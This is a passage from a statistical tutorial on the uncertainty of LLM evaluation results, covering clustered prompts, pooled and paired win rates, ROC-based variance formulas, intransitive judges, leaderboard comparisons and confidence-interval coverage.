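HumanEval has 164 programming questions. If researchers ignored that both models answered the same questions, two typical models with about 50% accuracy would need to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers per question lowers it further, to between 2 and 4.

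All of Wang's data are correctness scores, and Wang notes that the findings may not extend to other kinds of evaluation, but there is reason to expect a similar pattern in win rates. When evenly matched models have one pair of answers per prompt and no ties, the variances from data noise and prediction noise add up to 0.25, so data noise is larger only if τ² is above 0.125. Even if true win rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts, τ² would be 0.083. It could be larger if each prompt had an almost certain winner, for example because A refused half the prompts and gave much better answers to the rest.

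Prediction noise also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that the noise was mostly prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and mostly data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Results at one temperature are therefore a bad guide to how many answers to sample at another.

Messing found the opposite balance on MMLU, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times used two-thirds of the budget on repeats and left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a small pilot study, which prioritised new questions until they ran out and then new wordings of the instructions. Messing estimated accuracy instead of comparing models question by question, so the difficulty of the questions did not cancel out. Win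 rates are closer to Wang's comparisons in this respect, but a pilot with two or more answers per model is the only way to find out which source of variance is larger in a given study.

A pilot also allows researchers to choose the number of prompts in advance. Adapting Miller's sample-size formula to win rates, the number needed to detect a lead of δ over 50% is

N = 7.85 × [τ² + average Var(W_i)] / δ²

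where 7.85 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the lead. With four answers per model, detecting a true win rate of 52% takes about 1,480 prompts. Even with unlimited answers it takes about 785, so the 500-prompt study could not reach an 80% chance by sampling more answers. With four answers per model, it has that chance only if A's true win rate is at least 53.4%.

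### Clusters larger than a prompt

S/√N is too small if the prompts themselves come in related groups. Researchers often write a template and fill it with different names or topics, or ask a model to paraphrase each prompt several ways. If A handles one version well, it will probably handle the others well.

Suppose the 500 prompts come from 50 templates, with ten prompts each, and that the win rates of two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 1.23 points already allow for clustering within prompts, so this design effect multiplies the earlier one. The standard error becomes 1.23 × √2.8 = 2.06 points, and the interval runs from 48.0% to 56.0%. Because each template has the same number of prompts, the researchers can compute the standard error directly by averaging the ten win rates from each template and dividing the standard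 deviation of the 50 averages by √50.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can make a model behave badly in general, uses clusters of this kind. Each cluster contains a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them. This groups 195 observations into 75 clusters for one measurement, and 134 into 52 for another.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations in which the clustered standard error was on average 1.4, 1.6 or 2.1 times the ordinary one, depending on cluster size and the strength of the correlation. The paper recommends a mixed model, which estimates the variation between clusters and between questions separately. But in an early version of the simulations, such a model estimated both variances as zero and so missed the clustering.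 Miller's direct formula avoids this problem.

Clustering also affects safety tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that with 299 harmful requests, a model that complies with 1% of such requests has less than a 5% chance of passing. AdvBench has 520 requests, which is enough if they are approximately independent, as the calculation assumes. If shared templates gave AdvBench a design effect of 2, its 520 requests would be worth roughly 260 independent ones, fewer than the 299 needed.

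Not every group of similar prompts is a cluster in this sense. *GYROval* cites a result by Abadie and colleagues that the need for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the data, not just on whether results within a group are correlated. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts in each of five categories that its designers chose deliberately. If a claim is only about those five categories, the categories are fixed and only the prompts within them are a matter of chance. If the claim also covers other categories, the categories are the clusters, and five is well below the usual minimum of about 50 that *GYROval* gives. With few clusters, the estimated standard error tends to be too small.

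### Pooled win rates

S/√N works as the standard error of the same-prompt win rate because each W_i uses only the answers to prompt i, so the N values are independent. In the pooled win rate, an unusually good answer by B to one prompt lowers A's results on every prompt, so the total is not a sum of independent terms.

Medical statisticians met this problem when patients contributed several test results each. Obuchowski (1997), in *Nonparametric analysis of clustered ROC curve data*, solved it by extending the method of DeLong and colleagues. Like theirs, it begins with each answer's average result against all its opponents, but it then combines these results by cluster. If every prompt has the same number of answers from each model, the calculation is simple. Let P_i be the average result of A's answers to prompt i against all of B's answers in the study. Let Q_i be the average result of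 all of A's answers against B's answers to prompt i. The standard error of the pooled win rate is approximately

(standard deviation of the N values of P_i + Q_i) / √N

In the earlier three-prompt example, A scored 2, 4 and 0 while B scored 1, 3 and 5. The values of P_i are 1/3, 2/3 and 0, and those of Q_i are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the sums P_i + Q_i are 1, 1 and 0. Their standard deviation is 0.58, and the standard error is 0.33, though three prompts are far too few for a reliable estimate. The DeLong formula, which treats the two models' scores as unrelated, gives a standard error of 0.27.

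In that example, B did best on the prompt where A did worst, which made the pooled win rate less certain. Usually a hard prompt lowers both models' scores. A's answers to that prompt then beat fewer of B's, so P_i falls, but B's answers to it are easier to beat, so Q_i rises. These changes partly cancel, so treating the two models' scores as independent would overstate the standard error. Several answers by the same model to one prompt tend to be good or bad together, so they carry less information than the same number of answers to separate prompts, and treating them as independent would understate the standard error.

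Obuchowski's example has one reader's scores for 65 arteries from 36 patients, 14 of whom had both a diseased and a healthy artery. *ROC analysis of clustered data with R*, a guide to software for the method, reproduces the area under the curve, 0.984, and its standard error, 0.0108. Ignoring the correlation between diseased and healthy arteries in the same patient would lower the standard error only to 0.0104. This correlation is likely to matter more for prompts, since every prompt has answers from both models. In Obuchowski's simulations, tests that assumed independence gave too many false positives when results within a patient were correlated.

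*The Population and Personalized Areas Under the Receiving Operating Characteristic Curve*, by Michael and Tian, distinguishes a "population" area, which corresponds to the pooled win rate, from a "personalized" area, which corresponds to the same-prompt win rate. Obuchowski's variance is for the population area, so applying it to a same-prompt win rate would give the standard error of the pooled win rate instead. Michael and Tian also derive the joint distribution of the two estimates, so a researcher can test whether they differ by more than chance.

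Many later rank methods are better suited to trials that assign whole clusters to one treatment than to prompts. The test that Rosner, Glynn and Lee published in 2003 assumes that everyone in a cluster belongs to the same treatment group, according to *Eating, Sleeping, Consoling for Neonatal Opioid Withdrawal (ESC-NOW)*, the protocol of a trial in newborn babies. This is reasonable when a whole hospital changes its treatment, but a prompt that both models answer belongs to both groups. Davies Smith, Jairath and Zou (2024), in *Rank-based estimators of global treatment effects for cluster randomized trials*, also assign whole clusters to one group. They replace each person's result with the share of the other group that the person did better than, then fit a mixed model to those shares.

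Liu and Harrar describe a 2021 method by Cui and colleagues that allows both groups in the same cluster but gives larger clusters more weight. In simulations where a cluster's size was related to its results, the method's intervals often missed the value obtained by weighting every cluster equally. Liu and Harrar's own method estimates that value by averaging the probability of superiority over all possible ways of drawing one observation from each cluster. When every prompt has the same number of answers from each model, Obuchowski's method also gives the prompts equal weight.

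## Comparing two methods tested against the same baseline

Papers often test several new methods against one baseline and rank them by their win rates. Suppose methods A and C are each compared with baseline B on 500 prompts, with four answers per model, and A wins 55% of its comparisons while C wins 52%. As in the earlier 500-prompt study, each win rate has a standard error of 1.23 percentage points. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether A's three-point lead over C is more than luck, because the two win rates tend to rise and fall together.

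### Shared prompts and shared baseline answers

A and C answer the same prompts. If B refuses harmless medical questions, A and C will probably both do well on them, so a study that happens to draw many such questions will overstate both win rates. Researchers also often generate the baseline's answers once and reuse them, so a poor baseline answer, like b₃ in the grid at the start, raises both win rates.

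Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests on the same patients, since a patient who is hard to classify with one test is often hard to classify with the other. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, from a statistics program's manual, gives the variance of the difference between the two ROC areas:

Var(area 1 − area 2) = Var(area 1) + Var(area 2) − 2 Cov(area 1, area 2)

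DeLong and colleagues estimate the covariance from the same structural components as the variance of a single area, namely each patient's average result against the other group. With m diseased and n healthy patients, the estimate is

(covariance of the diseased patients' averages on the two tests) / m + (covariance of the healthy patients' averages on the two tests) / n

On a single prompt, the baseline's answers correspond to patients who take both tests, because both A and C are compared with them. A and C have separate answers, so only the baseline's answers contribute to the covariance. In the earlier prompt, A's answers scored 7, 5 and 3, and B's scored 6, 4, 4 and 2. If C's answers score 8, 5 and 1, the table shows how often A's and C's answers beat each of B's.

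| | B: 6 | B: 4 | B: 4 | B: 2 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.583 |

For each of B's answers, we multiply A's distance from its win rate by C's distance from its own. The four products add up to 0.111. Dividing by 3 gives a covariance of 0.037, and dividing that by B's four answers gives 0.0093. The corrected variance estimates are 0.0556 for A and 0.0903 for C, so the variance of the difference is

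0.0556 + 0.0903 − 2 × 0.0093 = 0.127

and the standard error is 0.36, compared with 0.38 if we ignore the covariance. The covariance itself needs no correction, because A and C never take part in the same pairing and so have no remainders in common.

### The difference on each prompt

With many prompts there is a simpler method. Let W_i(A) and W_i(C) be the two methods' win rates against the baseline on prompt i, and subtract one from the other:

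D_i = W_i(A) − W_i(C)

The average of D_1 through D_N is the difference between the two overall win rates. If the prompts are independent, so are the D_i, whatever the verdicts on each prompt have in common. The standard error is therefore

S_D / √N

where S_D is the standard deviation of the N differences. This is the same variance formula with prompts in place of patients. The variance of the D_i equals the variance of the W_i(A) plus that of the W_i(C) minus twice their covariance, so researchers don't have to calculate the covariance separately. The same trick works for ROC areas. *ROC class notes* subtracts the two tests' verdicts on each pair of patients and applies the single-area formula to the results.

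For ordinary benchmark scores, Miller recommends doing the same subtraction question by question and reporting the correlation between the models' scores. When a study has more than two models, an analysis of variance can test whether any of them differ. Mandujano Reyes shows that with only two models, this test is equivalent to checking whether the paired interval excludes zero.

If the 55% and 52% have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is

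√(1.23² + 1.23² − 2 × 0.5 × 1.23 × 1.23) = 1.23 points

A's lead is 2.4 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points. Treating the two win rates as independent would give a standard error of 1.74 points, a lead of 1.7 standard errors and an interval from −0.4 to 6.4. The conclusion therefore depends on a correlation that papers seldom report:

| Correlation between the two win rates | Standard error of the difference, points | Lead in standard errors |
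|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.13 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1.74 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.46 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 3.1 |

The correlation can be negative if A is strong where C is weak, for example if one training method helps with code and harms stories while the other does the reverse. Ignoring the correlation would then make the lead look more certain than it is.

The variances from the 500-prompt study show how a correlation of 0.5 could arise. The variance of a prompt-level win rate was 0.0756, of which 0.04 came from differences between prompts and 0.06/4 = 0.015 from the baseline's four answers. If those answers affect A and C equally, they add 0.015 to the covariance. If the two methods' true win rates have a correlation of 0.57 across prompts, that adds another 0.57 × 0.04 = 0.023. The covariance is then 0.038, half of 0.0756, which gives a correlation of 0.5 if both methods have the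 same variance.

If B generated new answers for its comparisons with C, the 0.015 would disappear, the correlation would drop to 0.3 and the standard error would rise from 1.23 to 1.46 points. Reusing the baseline's answers therefore makes the comparison between A and C more precise and avoids generating a second set.

### Overlapping intervals

A's 95% interval runs from 52.6% to 57.4%, and C's from 49.6% to 54.4%. The difference between two methods can be significant even when their intervals overlap, though many readers take overlap as a sign that the methods don't differ. With these standard errors, the intervals separate only if the gap between the win rates exceeds 4.8 points. A gap of 3.4 points is already significant at the 5% level if the win rates are independent, and 2.4 points is enough if their correlation is 0.5.

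Intervals that don't overlap always indicate a significant difference, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

Comparing each method only with 50% is also a mistake. A's interval excludes 50% and C's doesn't, so a paper could truthfully report that A significantly beats the baseline and C does not. That would still be true if the correlation were zero, but the difference between A and C would then not be significant.

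In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, human judges guessed which of two replies a person really wrote, so all the models share the real reply as a baseline. On chat conversations, the paper's new method had a win rate of 57% ± 5.0 points, and a rival that rewarded similarity to the real reply had 50% ± 5.5 points. The intervals overlap by 3.5 points, but a paired permutation test gives p = 0.022. This test repeatedly swaps the two models' labels at random on individual items and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one. Treating the published intervals as independent would give p ≈ 0.065.

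Pairing doesn't always matter this much. On Reddit discussions, the new method's win rate of 50% (plus or minus 5.1) was significantly higher than the 41% (plus or minus 4.5) of the model it started from, with p = 0.0095. The intervals overlap slightly here too, but treating the two win rates as independent gives almost the same p-value.

### When DeLong's test fails

Medical researchers often use DeLong's test to check whether a new blood marker improves a prediction model. They fit one model without the marker and another with it, then compare the two ROC areas on the patients they used for fitting. The models are nested, meaning that the smaller one is the larger one with the marker's weight set to zero.

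*Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models* (Seshan, Gonen and Begg, 2011) simulated useless markers. A test at the 5% level should wrongly declare such a marker useful once in 20 studies, but DeLong's test typically did so once in 5,000. It also missed many useful markers.

They identify two causes. First, the variance formula assumes that different patients' scores are independent, but the fitted scores all depend on the same estimated weights. Second, the marker's weight takes whichever sign fits the data better, so a chance association in either direction tends to raise the area. In one of their simulations, the test statistic had a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.23, when these should have been 0 and 1.

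Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, reply that this misuses the test, which DeLong and colleagues designed for comparing two fixed models on a separate set of patients. When Chen and colleagues simulated two fixed models of equal accuracy, the test gave false positives close to 5% of the time. Seshan and colleagues argue that the test is invalid even on separate patients. They disagree partly about the hypothesis, because Seshan and colleagues ask whether the marker has any value, while Chen and colleagues ask whether two trained models are equally accurate. The answers can differ, since a model that gives a useless marker some weight by chance will usually be slightly less accurate than one without it.

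Win-rate studies normally meet Chen and colleagues' conditions because researchers finish training the models before evaluating them on separate prompts. The test on the D_i is then valid for the two trained models, but not for the training methods in general.

A problem like the nested failure can still arise if researchers fit part of the analysis to the evaluation data. Length-controlled win rates, for example, come from a regression on the judge's verdicts that adjusts for answer length. The adjusted results on different prompts all depend on the same estimated weights, so they are not strictly independent. Researchers can allow for this by repeatedly resampling the prompts and refitting the regression each time. Choosing the best of many saved versions of A by its win rate on the evaluation prompts exaggerates A's lead and produces too many false positives, which is the opposite of the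 error in the nested case.

*Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma* (2026) cites a proof by Demler and colleagues that, for nested models, the difference in areas doesn't follow a normal distribution when the added marker is useless. A similar problem could arise in a win-rate study if two slightly different models always choose their most probable next word, because they might give identical answers to almost every prompt. If they differ on only six of 500 prompts, the D_i are zero on the other 494 and the normal approximation is poor. Random sampling avoids this, because even two copies of one model will then usually write different answers.

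### Beating the baseline by more without winning head to head

Even if A's lead over C is certain, it concerns their results against B. A judge who compares A and C directly may still prefer C. Suppose that on one prompt each model has three equally likely answers, and a perfectly consistent judge scores them as follows:

| Model | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | Beats B in 5 of 9 pairs |
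| B | 1, 6, 8 | Beats C in 5 of 9 pairs |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | Beats A in 5 of 9 pairs |

Against the baseline, A's win rate is 56% and C's is 44%, but C beats A 56% of the time. All three models have an average score of 5. If we add an equal number of prompts on which A and C always beat the baseline and tie with each other, A's win rate against the baseline rises to 78% and C's to 72%. C's win rate against A is still above half, at 53%, counting each tie as half a win.

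The same can happen when each model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Suppose a judge ranks the models A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two prompts out of three. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the problem of combining such comparisons into one ranking back at least to Condorcet, who studied majority voting in the 18th century.

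Judges can also create cycles by giving intransitive verdicts, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would do this for a quarter of all sets of three answers, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) counted intransitive verdicts for four sets of three models on AlpacaEval's instructions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured them for three judges of long-form answers. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV, a judge that the paper compares with language models, on every pair of 80 responses.

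| Source | Judge | Share of triples with intransitive verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | 0.8% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles is not far from the 25% expected from a judge that tosses a coin. The rates are not directly comparable, because they also depend on the answers being judged. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found the most cycles when all three models were similar in quality, as they often are when researchers compare variants of one training method. Most of these judges are old, so newer ones may be more consistent.

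Cycles on individual prompts largely cancel when results are averaged over prompts. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the overall win rates of 20 models. The sizes of the win rates were less consistent. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Part of this gap could be chance, since each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points with 805 instructions.

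JEV shows a similar pattern. When it preferred response A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 98% of cases. But its preference for A over C was at least as strong as the stronger of the other two preferences in only 80% of cases. Two methods' margins over the same baseline are therefore a better guide to which method is better than to how much better it is.

### Choosing the baseline or doing without one

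The choice of baseline also affects how many prompts distinguish A from C. If both beat B on a prompt, that prompt adds nothing to the difference between their win rates. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai et al., 2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. With the strongest model, o3, as the baseline, two other models had different results on only 45% of prompts on average, because o3 beat every other model on about 500 prompts. With o3 Mini, the best baseline by this measure, the share was 61%.

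They calculate that a study needs 617 prompts on which the two models' results differ to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model does better on 55% of them. With o3 as the baseline, that requires 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. Without ties, the two win rates would differ by 4.5 points, and using the standard error of the D_i gives almost the same total, about 1,370. Their test is one-sided, and a two-sided test would need more prompts.

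The baseline also affected the ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked the 22 models by comparing all 231 pairs. Compared with that ranking, the one based on the best baseline, Gemma 3 27B, reversed only 5 pairs, whereas the one based on o3 reversed 21. They recommend a baseline of medium strength for leaderboards, but prefer direct comparison when a study has few models. With three models, comparing every pair takes no more verdicts than comparing each with an outside baseline.

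Direct comparison is usually more efficient as well. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B 55% of the time and C beats B 52% of the time, then A beats C 53% of the time, so the lead to detect is 3 points either way. Suppose each model writes one answer per prompt and there are no ties. A direct verdict has a variance of about 0.25, while the difference between two verdicts against the same baseline answer has a variance of about 0.33, using the same variances as before. The direct comparison therefore needs about a quarter fewer prompts, and one verdict per prompt instead of two. It also shows which method wins without assuming that preferences are transitive.

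### Leaderboards that compare all pairs

A leaderboard can avoid relying on a single baseline by comparing every pair of models. Xu and colleagues did this for 20 models and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into a ranking. AlpacaEval's usual method, which uses a single baseline and corrects for length, put 173 of the 190 pairs of models in the same order as a ranking based on human votes. Comparing every pair raised this only to 177 and required ten times as many comparisons.

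If the models on the leaderboard are fixed, the prompt-by-prompt method still works. For each prompt, researchers average each model's win rate over all its opponents and subtract one model's average from another's. They then compute the standard error of these differences across prompts. This standard error remains valid because answers are reused only within prompts.

Twenty models give 190 pairwise differences, however, and if all the models were equally good, about nine or ten of those differences would still be significant at the 5% level on average. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that ranks inferred from each model's own interval are generally invalid. Their method builds intervals for the differences between models, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true differences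 at once. The differences that are clearly positive or negative determine which ranks a model could have, and models that the data can't separate remain unranked relative to each other.

Other claims are about the population of models from which a leaderboard's entries might have come. Huang studies one such claim: how often two entries score within five percentage points of each other. (The average win rate over all pairs is uninformative because the two win rates in each pair add up to 100%, so the average is always 50%.) The 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified form 8,911 pairs, of which 15.9% are this close. Treating the pairs as independent gives an interval from 15.2% to 16.7%. Four methods that account for pairs that share an entry give intervals 2.35 to 2.86 times as wide, and the widest is from 13.9% to 18.2%.

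The average over all pairs from one group is also a U-statistic, with a single sample instead of two. If M is the number of entries, its variance is approximately

4ζ₁ / M

where ζ₁ measures how much entries vary in their chance of being close to another entry. Four times as many entries halve the true standard error, but they give about 16 times as many pairs, so the naive standard error falls to a quarter. This explains the fall in the naive interval's coverage in Huang's simple model, described earlier, from 0.307 with 40 entries to 0.157 with 160. Methods that account for shared entries had coverage between 0.928 and 0.940.

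These results apply to claims about future entries. For the 134 existing entries and their recorded scores, 15.9% is exact and needs no interval. Huang also cautions that the entries are not a random sample from any known population, so the wider intervals describe the uncertainty there would be if they were.

A claim about how the same entries would do on new tasks needs another interval, computed by resampling the tasks. Resampling the 500 tasks gave an interval 2.1 points wide, compared with 4.3 points for resampling the entries. When Huang kept a random half of the tasks, 1.9% of pairs changed order on average.

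Huang cites one analysis where the correction mattered. The Deep Value Benchmark, which tests whether models generalise deep values or shallow preferences, reported p < 0.001 for a comparison over all pairs. Once the analysis accounted for the two entries in each pair, the p-value rose to 0.04. Huang does not estimate how many published conclusions would change.

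## Confidence intervals and how often they cover the true value

The intervals so far have run from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above. These intervals work well with hundreds of prompts and a win rate that isn't close to 0% or 100%. With 20 prompts and a win rate of 95%, a nominal 95% interval can contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. Statisticians usually measure this coverage by choosing a true value, simulating many studies from it and counting how many of the intervals contain it.

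Two examples show how the methods differ. The first is the 500-prompt study, in which A won 52% of verdicts and the prompt-level win rates had a standard deviation, S, of 0.275. The second has 20 prompts, again with four answers per model. A wins every verdict on 18 prompts and half the verdicts on the other two, so its win rate is 95% and S is 0.154.

### Five methods

The simplest method is a t interval. Its inputs are the N prompt-level win rates, W_1 to W_N, and it gives

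W ± c × S/√N

where W is their average. The multiplier c comes from Student's t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for error in S. It is 2.09 for 20 prompts and 1.96 for 500. The interval is symmetric, so near 0% or 100% it can include impossible win rates, and if A wins every verdict in the study its width is zero.

The second method applies the same idea to the log-odds, log(W/(1 − W)), which have no upper or lower limit. Their standard error is S/√N divided by W(1 − W). We add and subtract c times this standard error, then convert each end x back to a win rate with 1/(1 + e^−x). The ends always lie between 0% and 100%, and the interval extends further from W towards 50% than away from it. The method fails when W is 0 or 1, because the log-odds are infinite.

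A Wilson interval is designed for a proportion of independent wins. It contains every true win rate that lies within c standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated at that true rate. To use it for clustered verdicts, we need the effective sample size, the number of independent verdicts that would give the same precision:

n = W(1 − W) / (S²/N)

centre = (W + c²/(2n)) / (1 + c²/n)

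half-width = c × √(W(1 − W)/n + c²/(4n²)) / (1 + c²/n)

The effective sample size n is about 1,650 for the 500-prompt study and 40 for the small study. Setting n to the 8,000 verdicts would make the interval far too narrow. Setting it to the 500 prompts would give 47.6% to 56.3%, which is far too wide, because an average of 16 verdicts varies less than a single verdict. Miller found a similar error in the report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which applied the formula for right-or-wrong scores to fractional scores. The estimate of n is poor when there are few prompts.

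A bootstrap imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the study's own data. We draw N prompts at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keep every answer and verdict for each. We recalculate the win rate, repeat the process thousands of times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval. The same procedure works for statistics without a simple formula. With few prompts, the interval is usually too narrow. For 20 prompts and roughly normal data, it is about 9% narrower than the t interval, because it doesn't allow for error in S. The new samples also can't include kinds of prompt that the study missed.

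| Method | 500 prompts, 52% win rate | 20 prompts, 95% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| t interval | 49.6% to 54.4% | 87.8% to 102.2% |
| t interval on the log-odds scale | 49.6% to 54.4% | 80.7% to 98.9% |
| Wilson, effective sample size | 49.6% to 54.4% | 82.4% to 98.7% |
| Whole-prompt bootstrap | 49.6% to 54.4% | 87.5% to 100% |

The last method, a sign-flip test, gives a p-value instead of an interval. It is the paired permutation test described earlier, applied to the prompt-level win rates minus 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 means that swapping the two models' labels on a prompt reverses the sign of its result. The *evalci* software library for comparing models (Chandrahas, 2026) tries every combination of signs when there are 12 items or fewer and a random selection when there are more. For the 500-prompt study, the p-value is about 0.10, which is consistent with an interval that includes 50%. With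 five prompts, the two-sided p-value can't be below 2/32, or 0.063, even if one model wins on every prompt.

The sign-flip test is exact if the two models are interchangeable on every prompt, but a true win rate of 50% doesn't guarantee that they are. Suppose A's true win rate is 55% on nine-tenths of prompts and 5% on the rest, which averages 50%, and that the models write enough answers to measure the win rate on each prompt almost exactly. There is a 35% chance that a sample of ten prompts includes none of those on which A does badly. A then leads on all ten, and the test gives p = 0.002. The t interval and the bootstrap fail in the same way, because the ten results contain no evidence of the prompts on which A does badly.

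### Which part of the data to resample

A bootstrap is right only if its resampling matches how a repeat of the study would differ from the original. For a claim about prompts of the same kind, a repeat would have new prompts and new answers. The table shows the standard errors that four resampling schemes would give, on average, in the 500-prompt study.

| Unit of resampling | Standard error, points |
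|---|---|
| Individual verdicts | 0.56 |
| Answers, with the prompts fixed | 0.83 |
| Whole prompts | 1.23 |
| Prompts, then answers within each prompt | 1.48 |

Resampling individual verdicts repeats the mistake of the binomial formula.

Resampling answers while keeping the prompts fixed gives roughly the right standard error for these 500 prompts, but ignores the chance involved in choosing them. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, then used the results of three models to design simulations of 1,000 datasets each. In these simulations, resampling runs with the problems fixed produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the model's accuracy on problems in general only 11% to 46% of the time. Even for accuracy on the 99 problems themselves, coverage was only 86% to 91%, because resampling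 five runs understates how much they vary. Using an unbiased variance formula instead raised that coverage to 91% to 95%.

Resampling prompts and then answers within each prompt counts the random variation in the answers twice, because the prompt-level win rates already include it. In the example, resampling the answers adds about 0.034 to the prompt-level variance of 0.0756, which raises the standard error to √(0.110/500), or 1.48 percentage points. A nominal 95% interval would then cover the true value about 98% of the time.

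In July 2026, engineers at the job-search company Indeed compared two ways of resampling in 2,000 simulated studies. Each study simulated a classifier that assigns one of four labels and is right 70% of the time, with five runs on each of 200 inputs. When they resampled whole inputs, the intervals covered the true value 95.2% of the time and were 5.9 points wide on average. When they resampled inputs and then runs, coverage rose to 98.9% and the average width to 7.8 points, which is 31% wider than necessary. Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for the extra variance, and applying it to Indeed's simulation also gives intervals that are 31% wider.

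The size of the error depends on how much of the variation comes from repeated runs. In Indeed's simulation nearly all of it did, so the double counting was close to its worst. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, differences between problems mattered much more, and the extra step widened intervals by only 0.3% to 4.8%. They kept the step because bootstrap intervals were slightly too narrow with 99 problems, and the added width roughly offset this. Coverage was 94.9% to 95.6% with the extra step and 93.5% to 94.8% without it. But the two errors cancel only when they are similar in size. In the 500-prompt study, the extra step would widen the interval by 20%, while the bootstrap's narrowness would be negligible.

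Indeed also tested two other shortcuts. The first resampled inputs but kept only one random run from each, although the estimate averaged all the runs. Its intervals were as wide as if each input had only one run, and their coverage was close to 100%. The second reduced the runs on each input to their most common label. Its coverage fell to 6.7% with three runs per input and to zero with five, because taking the majority changes the quantity being estimated. If each run is right 70% of the time and there are only two labels, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. For the same reason, a researcher who turns each prompt's win rate into a single win or loss by majority no longer estimates the chance that one answer beats another.

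### Coverage in simulations

The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent values approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how many values are enough. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, generated 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and repeated the process with five random seeds. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, while Wilson intervals had close to 95% coverage at every size.

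Much of the shortfall in coverage comes from accuracies near 0% or 100%. With 20 independent verdicts and a true win rate of 95%, A wins all 20 in 36% of studies. In those studies, the normal interval has zero width and misses the true value. Across all studies, its coverage is about 64%. With 100 verdicts and a true win rate of 50%, coverage is 94.3%. Comparisons between similar alignment methods are usually closer to the second case.

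Arawjo compared more methods, mainly with 15 to 100 items. For right-or-wrong scores, the simulations used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%. For scores between 0 and 1, they used 14 distributions, including some with most scores near 0 or 1 and one with 70% of scores at zero. Arawjo ran each combination 2,000 times for single averages and 300 times for differences between two models on the same items. The table's Bonett–Price method is an adjusted normal interval for differences between paired right-or-wrong scores.

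| Data | Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| | t interval | 83.7% | 16.6% |
| | Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% |
| Scores from 0 to 1 | Log-odds t interval | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| | t interval | 91.4% | 37.6% |
| | Percentile bootstrap | 90.7% | 37.4% |
| Paired differences, right or wrong | Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% |
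| | Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% |
| Paired differences, scores from 0 to 1 | Log-odds t interval | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| | t interval | 94.9% | 86.7% |
| | Percentile bootstrap | 93.4% | 82.3% |

The averages depend on the mix of cases, and Arawjo deliberately included many extreme ones. For right-or-wrong scores, the bootstrap's coverage rose from 69% with 15 items to 91% with 100. On samples from real benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, the gaps were much smaller, with coverage of 96.1% for the log-odds interval, 94.8% for the t interval and 93.8% for the bootstrap.

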